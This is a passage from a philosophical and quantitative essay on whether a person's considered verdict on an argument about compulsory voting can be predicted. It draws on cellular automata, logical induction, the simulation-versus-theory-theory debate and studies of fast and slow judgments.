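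The case for calling Rule 110 irreducible is stronger. Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible because it is universal, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of five, then coloured the pattern 01010 black and the other 31 white. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. This is a correct forecast of an irreducible process, but it predicts only that one pattern will never appear, and they call it trivial.

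Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more interesting case in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. When its cells are grouped in blocks of two, it reduces to an automaton with four colours in which every cell keeps its colour forever. This coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. However, Albert and Culik had left part of their rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in by having cells copy themselves, which probably made lasting structures easier to find.

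The 240 successes don't show that Maya's verdict is probably predictable, because Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose whichever question had an easy answer, whereas Maya's predictor has to answer one chosen in advance. With blocks of four, there are 65,534 ways to colour the patterns using both black and white, and finding any one that passed the check counted as a success. The results do support Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that an irreducible process can still be predictable at less than perfect precision.

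### Nine considerations

Suppose Maya's verdict depends on nine considerations, such as whether parties would move to the middle and whether fines for not voting would fall on the poor. Each is equally likely to count for or against the argument, independently of the others. A predictor learns how she will judge eight of them but knows nothing about the ninth.

If Maya goes with the majority, the ninth consideration matters only when the other eight are split four to four. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways for eight considerations to favor one side or the other, and 70 of these are even splits. The predictor is always right in the other 186 cases and has a 50% chance of being right in the 70 even splits, so its accuracy is (186 + 35)/256, or about 86%.

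Now suppose that she accepts the argument if the number of favourable considerations is odd. Nobody decides this way on purpose, but it is a useful extreme. Whatever the first eight are, the ninth settles the verdict, so the predictor is right 50% of the time and might as well have known nothing. This is how accuracy grows with knowledge under each rule:

| Considerations known | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
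|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 64% | 71% | 79% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Odd number | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

(The eighth consideration doesn't help under majority rule because it can only confirm a lead or turn a lead of four to three into a tie, so it never gives the predictor a reason to switch.)

Making the reasoning longer changes little. With 99 considerations and one unknown, the predictor is right 96% of the time under majority rule and still 50% under the odd-number rule. If the predictor misses 11 of the 99, the same proportion as one in nine, accuracy under majority rule is about 89%. Accuracy depends more on how sensitive the verdict is to single steps than on how many steps there are.

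This sensitivity is also different from irreducibility, because a sensitive process can still have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell is black when exactly one of its two upper diagonal neighbours is black, so the colour of any later cell depends on whether an odd number of certain starting cells are black. Someone who knows every starting cell can check this easily, for any starting row, without working out the rows in between. But someone who is missing one relevant cell, which is equally likely to be black or white, can do no better than chance.

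Mathematicians have names for these quantities. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) defines the influence of an input as the probability that reversing it, with all the inputs set at random, reverses the output. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when each input has some small chance of being reversed. The second measure describes a predictor who has an opinion about all nine considerations but gets some of them wrong. The following table compares the two rules with a third, under which a single consideration decides everything:

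| | Majority | Odd number | One decisive consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that reversing one consideration, picked at random, reverses the verdict | 27% | 100% | 11% |
| Accuracy if the predictor is missing one, picked at random | 86% | 50% | 94% |
| Accuracy if the predictor has a 10% chance of misjudging each one | 82% | 57% | 90% |

So a verdict that depends on one thing is easier to predict than a majority verdict, if the predictor knows what that thing is. This is an instance of a general result. According to the "Majority is Stablest" theorem, which *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) presents, majority rule is roughly the least sensitive to random errors among evenly balanced rules in which no single input has much influence. The theorem has to exclude rules in which one input decides the outcome, because they are even less sensitive.

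### Which kind of rule human reflection resembles

People almost certainly don't reason by anything like the odd-number rule throughout. If Maya used that rule to consider the question twice, and each consideration had a 10% chance of striking her differently the second time, her verdict would change 43% of the time. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, judgments changed only 14% of the time, though the comparison is loose because those were quick judgments and participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

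The best argument for stability is that people have settled values, and the same values affect how they judge many considerations. Suppose that Maya dislikes compulsion so much that each of the nine considerations has a 70% chance of counting against the argument. If the majority of considerations decides her verdict, a predictor who knows only this tendency is right 90% of the time. Every thought Maya has on Tuesday might surprise the predictor, and she could still end the week with the verdict the predictor expected. Having many considerations also helps, because surprises in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

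Two things could make Maya's verdict fragile. One is that she may reject the argument because of a single objection, however much she likes the rest of it. Suppose there are nine possible objections, each with an independent 7.4% chance of convincing her, and any one is enough for her to reject the argument. She then has a 50% chance of accepting it. A predictor who knows how she will respond to eight of them is right 96% of the time, so her verdict isn't hard to predict if the predictor can list the objections. It is harder to predict if she thinks of an objection on Thursday that nobody has written down.

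The order in which considerations come to mind is a more serious problem. Suppose that five of the nine considerations favour the argument and four count against it, but Maya goes with the majority of the first three that occur to her. If the order is random, she accepts the argument in 50 of 84 cases, or 60%. A predictor who knows all nine and how she judges each can be right at most 60% of the time. If the split is seven to two, the figure rises to 92%. Order therefore matters most when Maya has no strong leaning. A week gives her time to think of more than three considerations, but the early ones could still affect what she reads next and how charitably she reads it.

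The same person may be easier to predict on some arguments than on others. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people to list the considerations behind their verdicts and say which way each one counted, then show predictors one, three, five or seven items from each list. Accuracy would rise gradually with more items if verdicts resemble a majority vote, but jump when predictors see a particular objection if that objection is decisive. People may invent some of their reasons afterwards, though, which would make their verdicts look more orderly than they were.

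A better test would intervene in the reasoning. After people have given their verdicts, researchers could show each of them a consideration they had missed, allow more time to think, and count how many change their minds. The researchers would have to track individuals, because a group average can hide these changes. Under the odd-number rule, a new favourable consideration would reverse every verdict, but if half the participants had accepted the argument at first, the other half would accept it afterwards and the average would stay the same.

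Researchers could measure the effect of order by giving everyone the same considerations in random order. If the share of people who accept the argument depends heavily on what they read first, knowing all their beliefs won't be enough to predict their verdicts. A close match between first reactions and considered verdicts would suggest that the verdicts are stable, although people might not have reconsidered very much.

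### Sound probabilities for a computation nobody has run

When Maya could go either way, the predictor has to give odds, and it isn't obvious what would make them correct. Suppose her reflection is a deterministic computation, and the predictor has the program and its input but no time to run it. The result is already fixed, like a distant digit of π. Under standard probability theory, a logical consequence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a result that follows from arithmetic must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has worked it out.

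Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set out a theory of probability for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. They imagine a market with a share for every statement in a formal language, including statements such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which settles the value of some shares.

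The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning their work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for building such a market. Each day it adds traders from a list to a single trading firm, giving less weight to those further down the list, and then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because each trader's bets must vary continuously with prices.

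Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this one condition that the prices become accurate long before the proofs arrive. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. Statement n is that the program outputs one of these three numbers on input n. If the price of statement n on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat. Its profits would be unlimited, which the condition forbids. The price of statement n on day n therefore has to approach $1 as n grows, even if the program won't finish on input n for another million days.

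They prove a similar result for cases with no such pattern. If 10% of the statements in a series are true, and no efficient method can pick out some that are true more often than the rest, the price of statement n on day n approaches 10 cents. An example is a series of claims that particular, very late digits of π are 7s, assuming nobody can predict these digits efficiently.

In Maya's case, statement n could be that a program reproducing her week of reflection accepts the nth argument on an endless list. If she accepts 30% of the arguments and no efficient method can tell which, the prices approach 30 cents without anyone having run the program on the argument being priced. These odds are sound in the sense that no efficient trader could keep making money from them, but they are no better than the base rate, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If an efficient method can spot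 arguments she tends to reject, the prices come to reflect that and the forecasts improve.

All this holds only in the limit. The prices eventually stay within any given margin of error, but the theorem sets no bound on how long that takes. One could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the price of any single statement on a particular day, such as "Maya will accept the argument about polarization next Monday."

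No one can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every statement and every level of confidence below 100%, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement has a proof. One could then find out whether any statement has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price was ever at or below a level after the day given for it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this would eventually happen for any unprovable statement. But no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof, just as none can solve the halting problem, so no such formula exists.

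"Logical Induction" also describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use". The algorithm is extremely slow, and there is no obvious way to direct it at one question. Even its long-run calibration can look poor for long stretches. Suppose statements come in ever larger groups, each entirely true or entirely false. A reasoner who can't predict the next group is right to give each statement a 50% probability, but may then see a billion true statements in a row.

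Other researchers have looked for standards that apply to a single estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. A predictor who gives Maya a 30% chance of accepting, but expects to say 40% after checking one more premise, should say 40% now. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues try to make this principle precise for estimates of mathematical quantities, and they find barriers to building an accurate estimator for two estimation problems.

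The clearest success so far with a practical amount of computation is in estimating averages. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the expected loss of a wide, untrained neural network without running it on any sample inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than averaging over samples, both in theory and in experiments. The equivalent for Maya would be to calculate how often she would accept if she lived the same week many times, without simulating any of those weeks. Nobody has a description of her reasoning that would make this calculation possible, and her reasoning may well lack the simple statistical structure of a random network.

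## Whether a predictor must think the argument through for itself

Maya's friends can often guess what she will think of an argument about compulsory voting, even though nobody can write down how she reasons. According to Jane Heal, they do this mainly by co-cognition, that is, by thinking about compulsory voting rather than about Maya's mind. If Heal is right, a predictor has to think about the argument but needn't copy Maya's reasoning step by step.

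Heal's opponents defend the "theory theory", which holds that people predict one another from general knowledge about how beliefs, desires and other mental states interact. People use most of this knowledge tacitly, without being able to state it, as they use the grammar of their language. The rival view, simulation theory, holds that people use their own minds as models of other people's. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, dates the modern dispute to 1986, when Heal and Robert Gordon each published a paper against the theory theory.

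### Thinking about voting in order to think about Maya

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the ability to think about a thought is an extension of the ability to think about its subject matter. A friend who wonders what Maya will conclude about turnout uses the same skills as when thinking about turnout. Heal rejects the view that predicting someone's thoughts about bank rates takes a separate body of knowledge about thoughts. That view treats bank rates and thoughts about them as different subjects, like bank rates and babies, where knowing about one doesn't help with the other.

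She compares this to thinking about possibilities. Someone who can infer from the rain that the streets are wet can also work out that the streets would be wet if it rained. It makes no sense to suppose that this person has separate theories of actual and possible rain. Similarly, the friend supposes that Maya's beliefs are true and works out what follows.

Heal accepts that people know some general psychology, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she doubts that they have a theory that would let them derive what particular beliefs lead to. Suppose Maya believes that compulsory voting would bring in millions of new voters, that most of them would be moderates, and that parties shift their positions to win votes. The friend can easily see what she is likely to conclude about polarization. But no familiar law of psychology connects these three beliefs with that conclusion.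 The friend sees the connection by understanding what the beliefs are about.

This argument depends on the premise that no theory of thinking that humans could know is specific enough to make such predictions. Heal suggests this premise but says she won't try to establish it in that paper. The closest she comes to defending it is pointing to the frame problem.

The frame problem began as a difficulty in artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a machine to reason about its actions has to tell it what each action changes and what stays the same. Pushing a cup across a table changes the cup's position, but not its colour or the price of tea. No programmer could list everything that doesn't change. Philosophers now use the name for a wider problem about relevance. Almost anything a person knows could bear on a question, yet people usually think of the few things that do without first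 ruling out everything else. It is very hard to state rules for doing this.

Suppose Maya reads that compulsory voting is enforced with fines. This might remind her of her uncle, of parking tickets or of an article about Australia. A full theory of her reasoning would have to specify which of these comes to mind and how much it matters to her. Heal points out that theory theorists must believe that someone could write down such a theory and that everybody already knows it tacitly, having learned it in early childhood. The friend who simulates Maya doesn't need the theory, because the friend's own memory brings up things that seem relevant.

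In *Folk Psychology*, Morton gives an example in which a theory would have to choose between many lines of reasoning. Someone wants a small coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells large ones. She could buy a large one and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for someone else to buy one and pay them for half. All of these make sense given her beliefs and desires. Morton thinks we can predict what people do in such cases because we expect them to reason in the way that seems natural to us. This works for Maya only to the extent that the same reasoning seems natural to her and to her predictor.

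The frame problem makes it hard to write down complete rules for human thinking, but a predictor doesn't need such rules to use Maya's past votes.

Heal also limits her claim to ordinary people in everyday life. She leaves open whether anyone will someday think about other people's thoughts in a different way. She is sympathetic to the more ambitious thesis that no future science could remove the need to simulate, but says she hasn't done enough to make it plausible. Unlike computational sourcehood, neither thesis requires a near-exact image of Maya's thinking, because two people can think about voting in quite different ways.

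### Two ways to use one's own mind

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, object that the word "simulation" covers processes that have little in common. Suppose Stich wants to predict what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123 + 456 + 789. Stich can do the sum himself, get 1,368, and predict that Nichols will too, because he thinks they are about equally good at arithmetic. Stich and Nichols call this "actual-situation-simulation" and agree that people do it. One could even predict how a drug will affect somebody by taking it oneself.

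This method fails when the predictor can't get into the target's situation, for instance because their beliefs differ. The predictor must then pretend to have the target's beliefs and desires and reason from them. If the result is a decision, the predictor attributes it to the target instead of acting on it. Stich and Nichols call this "pretense-driven-off-line-simulation". It requires abilities that doing a sum does not, such as reasoning from pretended beliefs in the same way as from real ones. Stich's success with the sum is therefore no evidence that people can predict one another by pretending. People might also be able to draw inferences from pretended beliefs but not make realistic decisions from pretended desires.

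Maya's predictor can easily read the argument and think about it for a week. But Stich and Nichols count the target's beliefs and desires as part of her situation, and nobody can adopt Maya's dislike of compulsion just by deciding to. So the predictor has to pretend, at least where they disagree with Maya.

Stich and Nichols also show that a predictor with a theory still relies on their own view of the world. In their example, from Bill Clinton's presidency, Nichols has to predict who Stich thinks would become president if Clinton died. Even if Nichols has a theory of how people draw inferences, he needs to know whether Stich believes that Al Gore is vice president. They have never discussed it, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Stich and Nichols conclude that nearly every account includes some kind of simulation, which makes it pointless to ask which side is right.

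### Verdicts that people fail to foresee

If people predict others by pretending, they shouldn't need to know any psychology. If the predictor's mind works like the target's and the predictor pretends to have the right beliefs and desires, any quirk in the target's decision-making should also affect the predictor's pretended decision, even if the predictor has never heard of it. Stich and Nichols therefore looked for quirks that people fail to predict.

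One piece of evidence comes from a 1975 experiment in which Ellen Langer sold people lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for more money than people who had been assigned one. In a later study, participants watched a videotape of someone setting a price for his ticket. Those who saw a version in which he had chosen the ticket did not predict a higher price than those who saw a version in which he hadn't. This evidence is shaky, though, because Kühberger and colleagues have questioned whether Langer's result replicates.

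The other quirk is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more for an object once they own it. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) let participants examine an engraved mug, imagine owning it, and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards, the participants received such a mug and had the chance to sell it. Their actual prices were systematically higher than the ones they had predicted. This result is especially hard for simulation theory to explain because the participants were predicting their own choices, so the error can't be due to a difference between two minds.

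Heal replied in *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability* (1996, reprinted 2003) that a predictor's beliefs can distort a simulation in several ways. A predictor might start the simulation with a belief that the target doesn't have. If a friend has already said that the target will take a job, the predictor might stop searching for reasons against it too early, or ignore the simulation's result. Stich and Nichols accepted all this and withdrew their claim that false beliefs can't affect a simulation. But Heal thought these distortions probably didn't explain the experiments.

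Her main reply was to restrict simulation to cases where one thought leads rationally or intelligibly to another. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so she wouldn't expect a simulation to predict the higher price. She uses "rational" more loosely than a logician or statistician would, because people have to make decisions quickly and she thinks it is proper for them to rely on analogies and habits.

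Stich and Nichols call this notion of rationality "suspiciously elastic". In an example by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. 96% of participants said Mr. Tees would be more upset. Stich and Nichols suspect that the participants are right, though they knew of no test of this. Strictly speaking, Mr. Tees has no more reason to be upset than Mr. Crane. If his reaction is intelligible anyway, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be intelligible to want more money for a lottery ticket one has chosen.

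Stich and Nichols make the same point about two mistakes in reasoning. After reading about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials by Stich and Nichols, people were good at predicting that others would make this mistake. But people are surprised that others go on believing something after learning that the evidence for it was fake. Heal calls the second mistake strikingly irrational. Stich and Nichols think the two mistakes differ only in that people can predict the first and not the second, not in how irrational they are. If they are right, Heal's restriction merely relabels the successful and failed predictions it was supposed to explain.

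Heal's *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, also reprinted in 2003, separates two claims. The first, that people run their own mental machinery off-line, has to be tested by experiment. Heal thinks we can know the second without experiments, namely that thinking about someone's thoughts involves thinking about the subject matter of those thoughts. The mug results count against the first claim but not obviously against the second. However, she said that the essay did not fully consider the role of rationality, so the charge of elasticity remains.

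Stich and Nichols suggest that she drop rationality altogether. On their version, pretended beliefs and desires trigger some of the mental processes that real ones do, and we can find out which only by experiment. They admit that we can't use this version to tell in advance where people will go wrong, but we can't use the theory theory for that either.

People's tendency to keep beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited could easily affect Maya's verdict. Suppose a study persuades her that parties would move to the middle, and she later learns that the researchers made up their data. A friend who thinks the matter through might discard the study and predict that she will return to her earlier opinion. A predictor who has read about the experiments on this tendency would think it more likely that she stays persuaded. Theory theorists emphasize this kind of general knowledge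 about minds, and here it predicts her verdict better than imagination does.

### Starting from a shared world

Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, defends simulation on grounds of efficiency. The brain already has a system for planning its own actions, so it can use that system to understand other people without building and storing a theory of how the system works. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only what has changed.

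According to Gordon, the brain doesn't normally sort facts into "facts for me" and "facts for you". If a woman steps aside to avoid a puddle, we explain this by the puddle, not by her belief that there is one. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into it, we correct for this by removing the puddle from the facts that are guiding him, and we may add the false "fact" that his path is clear. We also correct for position, since a bear walking towards me looks more threatening to me than to somebody watching from a distance.

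In Maya's case, this suggests that a predictor should start from their own verdict on the argument and correct it for what she doesn't know, what she gets wrong and where she stands. The method takes little effort if few corrections are needed. Gordon thinks it worked reasonably well in the small, close-knit groups people lived in for most of human history, but that predicting people from very different cultures requires extensive corrections. A predictor whose politics are opposed to Maya's might also need to make many corrections.

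But the method that takes the least effort isn't necessarily the only one. Gordon himself discusses work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who model how people infer goals from behaviour. They describe people as using a theory of how others plan but, as Gordon notes, accept that a simulation account would fit their data just as well. If both methods give the same predictions, we can't tell from a predictor's success which one they used.

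### Judging the argument and copying the judge

A predictor who follows Heal or Gordon has to judge the argument and allow for how Maya differs from the predictor. Judging the argument doesn't require copying her reasoning, just as the calculator didn't have to follow the schoolchild's steps. Stich could predict Nichols's sum by adding one whole number after another, even if Nichols adds column by column.

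But suppose Nichols forgets to carry the 1 from the units column and gets 1,358. Stich couldn't predict this answer from his own working. He would have to know that Nichols adds in columns and tends to forget what he has carried. Competent people can get the same answer by many methods, but their mistakes often depend on the method they use.

Morton notes that predictors who solve the problem themselves must then correct their answer if the target is better or worse at such problems. Predictions about political arguments need further corrections. Maya may reject the polarization argument because a politician she distrusts supports it, or accept it because she doesn't know about a study that contradicts it. A predictor can't learn about her loyalties or the gaps in her knowledge by examining the argument.

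Suppose Maya considers many new arguments, each with eight steps, and accepts an argument only if she accepts every step. She has a 95% chance of accepting each step, independently of the others, so her chance of accepting a whole argument is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A predictor who knows only this base rate and predicts 66% every time has an average squared error of 0.663 × 0.337, or about 0.223.

A second predictor, the checker, examines each argument by its own methods, such as looking up the figures and searching for counterexamples, and flags the argument if a step seems faulty. Suppose it flags 80% of the arguments that Maya is going to reject and 10% of those she is going to accept. Out of 1,000 arguments, this gives:

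| | Maya rejects | Maya accepts | Chance that she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 66 | 20% |
| Not flagged | 67 | 597 | 90% |

If the checker forecasts 20% for flagged arguments and 90% for the others, its squared error is about 0.114, roughly half the error from always forecasting the base rate. As Heal would expect, the checker reasons about the same subject matter as Maya, but it doesn't copy any of her thoughts.

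The 80% is an assumption, and how realistic it is depends on why Maya rejects arguments. Suppose the checker flags every argument she rejects because of a fault in it, but only 10% of those she rejects for personal reasons, which is no higher than its rate for arguments she accepts.

| Share of rejections due to faults in the argument | Share of rejections flagged | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.223 |
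| 50% | 55% | 0.170 |
| 78% | 80% | 0.114 |
| All | 100% | 0.055 |

So the checker reaches 0.114 only if more than three-quarters of Maya's rejections are due to faults it can find. If all her rejections are for personal reasons, its findings don't help predict her verdicts.

The checker also gives everyone the same forecast for a given argument. It is useful in this example because Maya considers many arguments of varying quality. But if 1,000 people consider the same argument and 66% of them accept it, the checker's average squared error can't be below 0.223. To do better, it needs information about each person, and even one fact can help a lot. If Maya has only a 50% chance of accepting a step about the state's right to compel people, her chance of accepting the whole argument falls from 66% to 35%. A predictor could learn of her doubt about that step from her opinions on conscription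 or seat belts, without simulating her.

Thinking about the argument helps most when the predictor is forecasting one person's verdicts on arguments of varying quality. Knowing the people matters more when the task is to predict which of several people will accept a given argument.

### Whether a learned model refutes Heal

A statistical model trained on large amounts of text can also forecast verdicts. If its forecasts are accurate, someone might say its success refutes Heal, since it seems to predict what people will think about voting without thinking about voting.

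Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, describe a human case of this kind. Pam follows a New Age religion that Jack knows nothing about. He hears that she believes Sam's karma "has been prigilated to his nsisim" and that a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". Jack can't tell whether she also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. He then hears four more of her beliefs, among them that hostile bekongs succeed unless someone "debinates" their victim, and that nobody will debinate a person in Sam's condition. Now he can work out that she probably does believe Sam will lose his Clear, though he still doesn't understand what any of it means. He needed more information about her beliefs to make this prediction, but he didn't need to understand the subject.

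Heal could answer that Jack at least understands words such as "unless", so he and Pam share some subject matter. Nichols and Stich therefore add Cam, who belongs to a sect that uses \* and % as connectives. Jack learns that when members have believed something of the form "p \* q" for more than three days, they also come to believe "%q". He can now predict one of Cam's beliefs without understanding even the connectives.

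These cases show that you can predict someone's thoughts without thinking about their subject matter. But Jack succeeds only because somebody has told him the relevant beliefs or the rule. Nobody has a list of rules for how Maya responds to arguments in ordinary English, and the frame problem is a reason to doubt that anybody could write one. Nichols and Stich agree that people couldn't get by in everyday life if they couldn't think about the same things as the people they are predicting, and they consider this too obvious to dispute.

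A learned model might resemble Jack with a vast number of rules that no person wrote. Its success would be evidence against the thesis that nothing could remove the need to simulate, which is more ambitious than Heal's claims about ordinary people and about humanly knowable theories. It wouldn't refute the first of those claims, because ordinary people don't predict their friends this way. It also wouldn't refute her claim that there is no humanly knowable theory of human thinking, because nobody can read such a theory off the billions of numbers in the model.

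Even that evidence would be open to dispute, because the model's training text is full of people arguing about voting, raising objections and reporting what changed their minds. Someone had to do this thinking before the model could learn from it, just as someone has to fill in a lookup table before a machine can use it. The model may also have learned from this text how to evaluate arguments. In that case it may forecast Maya's verdict partly by judging the argument, which is close to what Heal says her friends do.

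Heal's own work suggests that calling the model a theory or a simulation wouldn't settle much. She imagines carrying a spare heart and using it to test how other people's hearts will respond to climbing stairs. The predictions would depend on the spare heart's features as a theory's predictions depend on its axioms. She argues that, by the usual definition of tacit knowledge, anyone who could consult this heart would have a tacit theory of hearts, and the same goes for a spare mind. A model that contained something like a human reasoner would therefore count as both a simulation and a theory.

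Experiments could reveal more about how the model makes its forecasts. Stich and Nichols propose studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If these people use the same mechanism to predict others' decisions, their predictions should be impaired in similar ways. If they use a separate theory, they might predict others normally. Researchers could similarly train a model to overlook one kind of fallacy, then ask it to forecast the verdicts of people who notice that fallacy. If its forecasts get worse only on arguments containing the fallacy, the model was probably relying on its own judgment of them. If the forecasts stay accurate, it probably has separate knowledge about how people respond.

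Researchers could also write an argument with a subtle flaw of a kind that nobody has discussed in print, and ask the model whether careful readers will accept it. A model that only reuses recorded reactions would have none for this flaw, so it would probably predict that readers will accept the argument. The model would have to find the flaw itself to predict that readers will reject the argument because of it.

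## How well first reactions and past records predict considered verdicts

A predictor can also forecast Maya's verdict on the compulsory voting argument without thinking about the argument itself. The predictor could ask for her first reaction and assume it will last, look up her verdicts on earlier arguments, or find out what other people concluded about this one. These methods involve neither copying her reasoning nor judging the argument on its merits, so their results show how much accuracy a predictor loses by skipping both.

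Such results apply to Maya only if the argument was new to the people whose verdicts were predicted and those people had enough time to change their minds. Most available studies meet at most one of these conditions.

### Other people's answers to the same question

In 2018, Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people to test whether machine learning could predict slow judgments. They recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. For some questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, participants had to make a rough estimate without looking anything up. For others, they could search the web to judge whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true.

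For estimation questions, participants gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during the 180 seconds after that. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants therefore gave their final answers after at most about four minutes of thought on estimation questions and eight minutes on political claims.

The algorithms had to predict the last of the three answers. The researchers always hid the person's second answer to the question, and hid the first answer 80% of the time. An algorithm therefore had to rely mostly on other people's answers to the same question and on the person's answers to other questions. These were the squared errors:

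| Method | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everybody's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Recommender method that looks for patterns across people and questions | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Neural network that learns a profile of each person and question | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

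The best method used neither the question's text nor the person's identity. Compared with always predicting 50%, it reduced the error by 29% on estimation questions and by 10% on political claims.

The 50% predictor scores well below 0.25 here because participants often hedged. If someone answers 70%, the predictor is off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. It would score 0.138 if everyone answered either 13% or 87%.

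Hedging also explains why the true answer predicts people's answers so poorly. If someone gives a true statement a 60% chance, a predictor who expected 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while one who expected 50% has an error of 0.01. The score of 0.216 also measures how accurate the participants were, because the squared error is the same whether we use the truth to predict their answers or their answers to predict the truth. Their slow answers on political claims had a squared error of 0.242 against the truth, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

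These scores determine people's average confidence in the correct answer. Let x be the probability a person gives to the correct answer, minus 0.5. The 50% predictor's error is the average of x². The error of the predictor who gives the true answer is the average of (0.5 − x)², which equals 0.25 minus the average of x plus the average of x². For estimation questions, the average of x is therefore 0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.172, so people gave the correct answer a probability of about 67% on average. A predictor who knows the truth and always expects 67% confidence in it should score about 0.138 − 0.172² = 0.108, which is close to the 0.111 in the table for the average response given the truth.

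On estimation questions, then, other people's answers predicted a person's considered judgment better than the truth did. On political claims, the truth was the better predictor, perhaps because there were fewer answers to learn from. On average, only about three people had answered each estimation question and about two had answered each political claim. A predictor who could ask hundreds of people about Maya's argument would have much more data.

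Quick answers from other people were useful too. The researchers repeated the test after deleting 97% of the slow answers from the training data. The best squared error on estimation questions rose to 0.112, still 19% below the error from always saying 50%. On political claims, the best error rose only from 0.123 to 0.127.

Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations. The fast and slow judgments were too alike for the study to be a strong test of whether one can predict changes of mind. Differences between individuals were also hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of their answers and checked the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Half the participants had answered five questions or fewer, which is very little evidence of how somebody thinks. The neural network's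 poor results therefore don't show that a long record of Maya's past verdicts would be useless.

The questions were probably new to most participants, but other people had already answered them. Evans and colleagues point out that a method that relies on other people's judgments doesn't work on a question nobody has answered. For Maya's argument, the predictor could get around this by paying other people to think about it for a week. This would still be a shortcut, since their reasoning need not resemble hers, but someone would have to do the week of thinking.

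### Repeating the first reaction

Psychologists have measured how often people change their first answer when given more time to think. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four experiments with two kinds of problems. In one kind, participants learned, for example, that a group consisted of 995 I.T. technicians and 5 boxers and that a person drawn from it was strong, then judged whether that person was more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician.

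In the other kind, participants judged whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. This is close to Maya's task, since participants were judging an argument and their existing beliefs could mislead them.

Each participant gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked over a final answer. In two of the experiments, the first answer had to come within three seconds. Bago and De Neys chose this limit because another group had needed almost that long just to read a problem and click on something. In two experiments, participants also had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, which made it harder to reason. The results hardly varied between the four experiments, and these are the averages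 for problems in which the tempting answer was wrong:

| | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong at first, then correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct at first, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answers 13% of the time on stereotype problems and 10% of the time on logic problems, so predicting that each person would keep their first answer would have been right 87% and 90% of the time. Always predicting the most common final answer would have been right 60% and 52% of the time. Using the table to turn each first answer into a probability for the final answer would give a squared error of about 0.115 on stereotype problems and 0.087 on logic problems, compared with 0.24 and 0.25 for predicting the base rate.

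When people's final answer was correct, their first answer had usually been correct too, in 75% of cases on stereotype problems and 88% on logic problems. These results surprised many psychologists, because a popular theory holds that intuition produces a tempting wrong answer and slow thinking corrects it.

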